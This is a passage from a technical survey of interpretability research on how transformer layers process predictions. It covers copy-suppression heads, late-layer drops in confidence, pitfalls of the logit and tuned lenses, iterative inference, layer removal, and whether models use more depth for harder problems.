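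McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query made from a token's unembedding row matches that same token best. For 84.7%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits fall most. They then kept only this behaviour and replaced the rest of the head's output with averages. To measure how much of the head's direct effect survived, they used

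$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole effect removed}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression is most of what the head does on ordinary text, though not all of it.

Why would training produce a head that argues against the model's own prediction? One possible reason is calibration, which means that a token with a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model gives a token probability $p$, its only rival gets $1-p$, and the token is right with frequency $q$. The average training loss is

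$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and it is lowest when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.8, a model that gives the token 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93. Lowering $p$ to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.50, and the token still ranks first. A model that copies too confidently can therefore gain from a head that pushes the other way.

Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence more than any other head. As expected, removing its direct effect concentrates the model's output on fewer tokens. But McDougall and colleagues also report that this removal moves the model from net overconfident to net underconfident, the opposite of what their measure should show if the head reduces overconfidence. They don't claim to know why such heads form. The heads may develop to undo naive copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect.

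In Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John, the suppressing heads lower the right name's logit, but not enough to change the model's top prediction. Their effect would be visible in a plot of that logit but not in a plot of the name's rank.

### Lower confidence in the last layer

In the capital-city task, too, looking only at rank hides a late fall in the answer's probability. Merullo and colleagues described a final stage in which the answer stays ranked first. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) instead tracked probabilities in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". In GPT-2 small, the capital's probability overtakes the country's at layer 10, and then both drop sharply. The drop is smaller when the prompt contains solved examples.

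Lv and colleagues attribute the loss to two processes in the last layer. Most of its heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them add vectors that favour common tokens such as "and" and "the". The MLP then pushes the state towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur. When they stopped those heads from reading earlier positions and subtracted the MLP's constant push, the capital's probability rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

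They saw the late drop in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models, and call it a universal defence against overconfidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives this idea some independent support. It identifies neurons that make the output less certain and move it towards how often each token appears in general, which is a sensible guess when the context gives little help.

The evidence for the MLP's role is weaker. Lv and colleagues call it anecdotal because they could test that role only in GPT-2 models. Raising the capital's probability also doesn't show that the original probability was too low, since only the capital is counted as correct for these prompts. "The capital of France is" can also continue with "not" or "a", and without examples GPT-2 tends to write "not". So a correction to the model's confidence can also change its answer, especially when the leading token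 was only slightly ahead.

### Telling these cases apart

Suppose the lens gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 in a middle layer and 0.30 at the output. That fall alone is compatible with all of the following:

| Possible cause | Ranking at the output | Middle layers on other prompts | Result of neutralising the late components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer overwrites the right one | A wrong answer is first | They favour whichever answer is right | The right answer comes out |
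| The model becomes less confident | The right answer is usually still first | They favour whichever answer is right | The same answer comes out with a higher probability |
| The lens misreads the middle layers | Either may be first | They favour the same token regardless of the question | The right answer comes out no more often than before |

Ranks and logit differences can distinguish most drops in confidence from real reversals, in which another token overtakes the right answer. Detecting decoder bias requires running the lens on prompts with different right answers. The intervention is harder to design because the replacement must not itself supply the right answer.

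In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models answered "dog" at most 12% of the time. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every prompt at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

However, the accuracy counts only prompts where "dog" is right. If the lens ranked "dog" higher at those layers for any animal, it would score 100% there too. This is a serious possibility because accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% on the control prompts, whose examples had balanced labels. Liu argues that the comparison removes any bias, since both sets of prompts use the same lens. That holds for the difference between the two sets, but not for the claim that both contain the right answer in the middle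 layers. Running the lens on descriptions of cats would show whether it ranks "dog" higher regardless of the animal.

Liu also replaced the attention outputs of five layers with those from a matched control prompt, which recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog". This shows that the misleading examples act through those layers. But the control prompt had balanced labels and the same description of a dog, so the replacements could have supplied "dog" and produced the same recovery even if the original run had never held that answer.

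A neutral replacement avoids this problem. For each head after the layer where the right answer seemed to lead, one would replace the output with its average over prompts covering all the possible answers, so that the replacement favours none of them. If the model then gives the right answer, the information must have come from the rest of the run. Halawi and colleagues came close to this when they set the outputs of GPT-J's late heads to zero, since zeros carry no information about the text. The late MLPs and the output step still ran, so the model itself produced the recovered answers. Their scoring rule also corrects for a fixed preference among labels, so this is the strongest case of a right answer being overwritten.

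Even a neutral replacement can mislead when other components change their output in response. Removing the heads that copy "Mary", for example, leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's two suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation on that task. It is therefore safer to neutralise the late components together as well as one at a time. For letter counting, that would mean replacing the attention and MLP outputs of the last two layers with averages over prompts balanced between 1, 2 and 3. If accuracy stayed near a third, those layers would not be what prevents the model from giving the right count.

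## Do the layers refine one guess gradually, or does the answer arrive in a few steps?

Whether the layers refine a guess gradually depends largely on which half of the network they are in. In most models tested, the later layers make many small additions that move the lens reading towards the output, and removing any one of them usually leaves the answer unchanged. Earlier layers mostly gather and combine information from the prompt, and show little sign of improving a running guess. Lens readings alone often can't distinguish gradual refinement from a few large steps, because each can look like the other.

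### What iterative inference claims

The idea that layers gradually refine one guess comes from image recognition. Residual networks (ResNets) are image classifiers that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that groups of successive layers in such networks keep improving their estimates of the same features, whereas the popular view was that each layer computes new, more abstract features.

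Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, turned this into something one can measure. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the output step reads the state $h$ directly, so that it is high when the right answer gets a low probability. If each layer $k$ adds only a small vector $F_k$, then approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{k-1})$$

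The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a layer's product is negative if the layer moves the state towards a lower loss. Training lowers the final loss, so it also lowers the whole sum. In the strict sense, iterative inference means that every layer's product is negative. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because one layer could raise the loss as long as others lower it by more.

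Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to language models. In their case, the loss in this formula is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit lens assigns to the correct next token.

A layer that regularly moved the state towards a higher loss would count against the strict claim. The looser claim that the guess improves gradually would be doubtful if the logits of the likely answers barely changed for many layers and a single layer then separated them. It would also be doubtful if removing or reordering layers usually broke the model, because a series of small, independent corrections should still work with one missing.

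### Jumps and smooth curves

The three-token toy model, whose answer is B, meets the strict claim at every layer:

| Read after | Logit of B minus logit of A | Top token | Loss | Cosine between the layer's addition and the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −2 | A | 2.14 | |
| Layer 1 | −1 | A | 1.32 | −0.73 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | B | 0.31 | −0.71 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | B | 0.13 | −0.71 |

The cosine is −1 if a layer moves the state in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and 0 if it moves the state at right angles to that direction. The cosine is about the same for all three layers, so the sudden change of the top token at layer 2 is not evidence against gradual refinement.

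The jump looks even sharper in a deeper model. Suppose the answer has only one competing token and starts 10 logits behind it, and each of 40 layers closes the gap by 0.5, so that the answer ends 10 logits ahead. The answer takes the lead at layer 21, and its probability rises from 0.12 after layer 16 to 0.88 after layer 24. Most of the change in probability happens within eight layers, although all 40 change the logit gap equally.

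Averaging over prompts can also make sudden changes look gradual. If the answer suddenly becomes the top prediction at a single layer on every prompt, but that layer varies between 10 and 30, the share of prompts with the answer on top will rise smoothly over those twenty layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the perplexity of tuned-lens readings falls with each layer, but they averaged over 16.4 million tokens, so sudden changes on individual prompts could produce the same curve.

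### Testing the updates

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine in four ResNets that sort small photographs into ten classes. It was negative throughout, and most negative in the later blocks of the deeper networks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state far more than the others, and removing them ruined the predictions. The researchers concluded that early blocks build new representations and later ones refine them.

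They also looked at borderline images, where changing the probability by less than 10% would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Near the end of the network, the next block corrected a sizeable share of the borderline mistakes. So even small refinements change the top answer when two candidates are close.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B and found that the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far larger than chance would produce. They compared whole sequences at once, as vectors of about 8.4 million entries, and 95% of random pairs of vectors that long had a cosine above −0.0006.

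A cosine of −0.05 also means that only 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's update lies along the gradient. The rest must serve some other purpose or affect the loss in ways a first-order approximation misses.

The test is easier to pass if one computes the gradient the usual way, back through the later layers. A layer that stores an intermediate result such as 21 then counts as lowering the loss, because later layers turn the 21 into the answer. A negative cosine with this gradient therefore fits a calculation in steps as well as a gradually improving guess.

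### Frequent tokens in the first layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to read the top token after each layer, on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most frequent, they replaced it almost every time.

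The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Without context, the best guess is a very common token, and later layers can improve on it as they bring in context. Replacing "the" with "Warsaw" seems more like substitution than refinement. The term fits better if the guess is the whole probability distribution, which could start close to general word frequencies and gradually shift towards the answer.

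But the tuned lens would return frequent tokens even if the early states contained no information about the text. In that case, the best its training could do is to give one fixed distribution $q$ at every position, and the average KL divergence from the model's final distributions $p_L$ is lowest when

$$q = \mathbb{E}[p_L]$$

Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of the tuned lens's correction in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from a constant. If that constant dominated the reading, the top token would always be the one the model gives the most probability on average, probably "the" or a comma. The reading would then reflect the lens's training, even if the model had not guessed anything.

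One of the study's several replies is that all layers use the same training loss, so a bias in the loss should make frequent tokens dominate in every layer, not just the early ones. This addresses a general bias but not the concern about uninformative states, because later states do contain information.

The researchers also checked that the tuned lens doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability on average. In early layers, its average probability for each token matched the final layer's. But the fixed distribution above would also pass this check. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.60 at one position in ten and almost none elsewhere, an average of 0.06. A lens that gives it 0.06 everywhere has the same average. If no other token has a higher average, the lens ranks "the" first at every position, while the model ranks it first at only a tenth of them.

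The most informative check was to train a new lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less towards the loss. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, so it is less likely that the lens learned to favour "the" simply because it is frequent. But the researchers reduced the weight of only this token. The lens's correction shifts a vector that all tokens share, so it could still have raised "the" along with similar words such as "a".

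The first layer's state probably holds some useful information, if only about the current token, because 20% of the early choices survive. A lens with no information would name the same token at every position and match the model's final prediction only as often as the model outputs that token. The ten most frequent tokens together make up only a third of the final predictions, so any single one probably accounts for much less than 20%. This doesn't show that later layers use the early preference for frequent tokens, and they may overwrite it.

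### Removing and swapping layers

Interventions such as removing a layer avoid the problem of what the lens adds. In the toy model, removing only layer 1 or only layer 3 leaves B ahead, but removing layer 2, which contributes most, leaves A and B tied. In a real model, Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers in turn. Removing the first did serious damage, but removing any other barely changed the model's perplexity.

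In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was again catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. We would expect this if neighbouring layers mostly add independent contributions, because a swap keeps both.

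These results fit gradual refinement better than a process in which each layer needs the previous one's output. But they are averages over ordinary text, where few tokens require a long chain of steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that earlier studies of removed or reordered layers all found mathematics to be a notable exception. For example, when Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, its score on the MMLU exam questions barely changed, but its score on maths problems fell substantially. So a model might refine its guess gradually for most tokens and still need its layers in order for arithmetic.

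Stopping at a middle layer, known as early exit, is a harsher test than skipping one layer because it removes all the later layers. It works best for tokens that are easy to predict. In the tuned-lens study, the top token after layer 10 matched the final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a punctuation mark or a function word, such as "the" or "of", as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

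### Four phases

Lad and colleagues propose that models go through four phases. They base this on the interventions and on measurements in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models:

| Phase | Where | What the layers seem to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine the pieces of words and names | Removing or swapping the first layer breaks the model |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up information from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens makes little progress |
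| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn that information into candidate tokens | The logit lens approaches the output |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove unneeded features and adjust confidence | Neurons that lower tokens' logits outnumber those that raise them |

The first of these phases can be very short. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces the joining of English word pieces in Llama2-7B to layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece's own embedding. These are two distinct operations in a fixed order, unlike gradually improving a next-token guess.

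The strongest evidence for gradual refinement comes from the second half of the layers. Lad and colleagues found that "prediction neurons", MLP neurons that each raise the logits of a small set of tokens, become more common from about the midpoint and peak in number at around 85% of the depth. To test whether these neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to tell whether the next token was "ing". Probes that read several neurons did better than any probe that read only one, so no single neuron determined the prediction. As more layers add these partial contributions, the right token's lead can grow gradually.

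The feature engineering phase fits iterative inference less well. If every layer improved a guess, the logit lens output shouldn't stay nearly unchanged for so long. The tuned lens does show progress there, but it may be predicting what later layers will do with the features. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between phases are fuzzy, phases can overlap, and averaging over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

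Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time on ten maths word problems. For each later layer $k$, they measured how much its own contribution changed:

$$\frac{\lVert F_k - \bar F_k \rVert}{\lVert F_k \rVert}$$

Here $F_k$ is what the layer adds in the normal run and $\bar F_k$ is what it adds after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did, both at the same position and at later ones. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but affected the current prediction about as much. The second-half layers therefore matter but depend little on one another.

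Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Each layer's contribution becomes smaller relative to the residual stream and starts to reinforce what is already there instead of partly cancelling it. The logit lens's top five tokens also begin to match the model's. Together with the skipping results, this is good evidence that the second half of this model mostly refines its prediction. The evidence doesn't show that refining is all the second half does, since ten problems could easily miss a rare but necessary chain of steps.

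### Do harder problems use more layers?

Some tokens need fewer layers than others. The tuned-lens study tracked factual answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", in Pythia-6.9B. The first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the prompt.

Function words also appeared much earlier than nouns and verbs, at around layer 5 compared with layer 20. But if a lens returns "the" by default, "the" will seem to appear early whenever it is the right token. The study found the same order with the settling layer, but the problem remains because a correct default may stay the top prediction throughout.

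A more demanding question is whether a model uses more layers when a problem has more steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score:

$$d = \sum_{\ell} \ell\,\frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The score is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by $e_\ell$, the effect of skipping layer $\ell$, so it rises if the later layers matter more. It stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of maths problems, and across factual questions with different numbers of steps. Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the overall change in the residual stream and likewise found no systematic link between difficulty and depth on common-sense and maths questions.

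The flat score is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures only a layer's effect on later positions and leaves out its effect on the token the model is about to produce. If the last steps of a calculation happen in late layers at the final position, as they seem to in Claude Opus 4.5's chained sum, the score would not include them.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state at one prompt token, after a given layer, with an average state containing no information about the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in a sum mattered until about the middle of the network, and those used in later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. This shows by which layer the model has finished reading the numbers, but the last position could still combine them in several steps after that.

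They also tested whether larger models compute anything new with their extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. That would explain why extra depth doesn't automatically let a model take more steps. But averages over whole states could easily hide a small new computation.

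### Chains of family relations

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled the number of steps more carefully. In one of their short stories, Michael has a son named John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The answer is always one of fourteen single-token words, so the model has to find it in one pass through its layers.

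The researchers applied the logit lens to models of up to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, family words as a group became highly probable around two thirds of the way through the layers, which narrowed the prediction to the right kind of word but not yet to the answer. In most of the smaller models, the probability of the right word began to rise at the same layer however long the chain in the story was, and accuracy was poor. In several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

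This is the first sign in this line of work that ordinary pretrained models use more depth for harder problems, but it is limited because the models are also less accurate on long chains. If the evidence for the right word builds more weakly on those prompts, that word will become the top prediction at a later layer even if the model processes short-chain and long-chain stories at the same layers.

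Curth and colleagues used activation patching to see when information about a relation moves. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original state at one position and layer. In longer stories, the information left the relation's own position at an earlier layer. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but only in stories that originally consisted entirely of brothers and sisters. So the models seem to start moving information sooner for longer chains, a difference that can't be seen from when the answer appears.

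Training on the task made the effect clearer. The researchers finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. With LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weights (here only in the attention layers), the answer still appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. When they trained all the weights, the answer appeared earlier for short chains and later for long ones, especially in larger models. In both cases, patching showed that the models used more layers to move information for longer chains.

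In the process, the fully finetuned models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 14 to over 1,000, compared with about 14.5 after LoRA. They also did worse on chains longer than those in training, while the LoRA models coped well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model can't devote all its layers to reasoning because it needs some of them for other work, such as joining word pieces. Consistent with this, small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps. A transformer can evidently learn to adapt how much depth it uses, but ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage this.

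Family words also lost probability in the final layers of almost all the pretrained models, most of all in Phi-4-Reasoning. On ten-step stories, its accuracy reached up to 50% at middle layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. The researchers suspect that the prompt format didn't match the one used in the model's later training. If so, the late layers changed how the model would continue the text rather than correcting its reasoning about the family.

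### A model that repeats its layers

Iterative inference should be easiest to see in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that simply sharing blocks in ResNets led to poor performance, but later designs have made it work. The language model Huginn-3.5B is a depth-recurrent transformer, which means it reuses some of its layers. It has two opening blocks, four blocks (R1 to R4) that it runs in a loop, and two closing blocks called the coda. With sixteen passes through the loop, a token goes through 2 + 16 × 4 + 2 = 68 blocks.

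Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded Huginn's hidden states as it worked on small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, instructed to give only the answer. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the two closing blocks before the output step. On 100 problems, under both lenses, the rank of the final prediction swung up and down by large amounts once per pass instead of improving smoothly from block to block.

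The two lenses also gave different results for the same states. After R4, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens's top five tokens were almost all numbers. After R1, the logit lens gave many numbers, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

The coda reads R4's states best, as expected, because it normally receives its input from R4. Different blocks seem to store similar information in different forms, like the rotated version of the toy model, so the swings probably don't mean that the answer repeatedly appears and disappears. To see whether the loop refines a guess, one has to compare the same block across passes.

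Lu and colleagues tracked the ranks of the intermediate result and the answer, using R3 under the logit lens and R4 under the coda lens. Out of 2,000 problems, they kept only the 67 that the model solved and in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, for example, they followed both 6 and 7. Both digits rose quickly during the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked higher than the intermediate result. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result might be expected to rise first. On most problems the two digits swapped places around the sixth pass, which the researchers leave unexplained.

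They reasonably see little evidence of step-by-step work in this result, but it is also weak evidence for gradual refinement. Their only comparison token was "the", and almost any digit should outrank "the" when the answer is a number. Tracking a digit that is neither the answer nor an intermediate result would show how much of the rise is specific to the sum. They also didn't replace the 6 with another number to see whether the answer changed. That kind of test provided evidence of an ordered calculation in Claude.

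On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written working rose from 3.1% with four passes through its loop to 4.9% with 32, and stayed at about that level with up to 256. When the model could write out its steps, it solved 24.9% with 64 passes under the stricter scoring. So the loop seems to provide most of its benefit within a few dozen passes, and running it longer doesn't replace writing out the steps.
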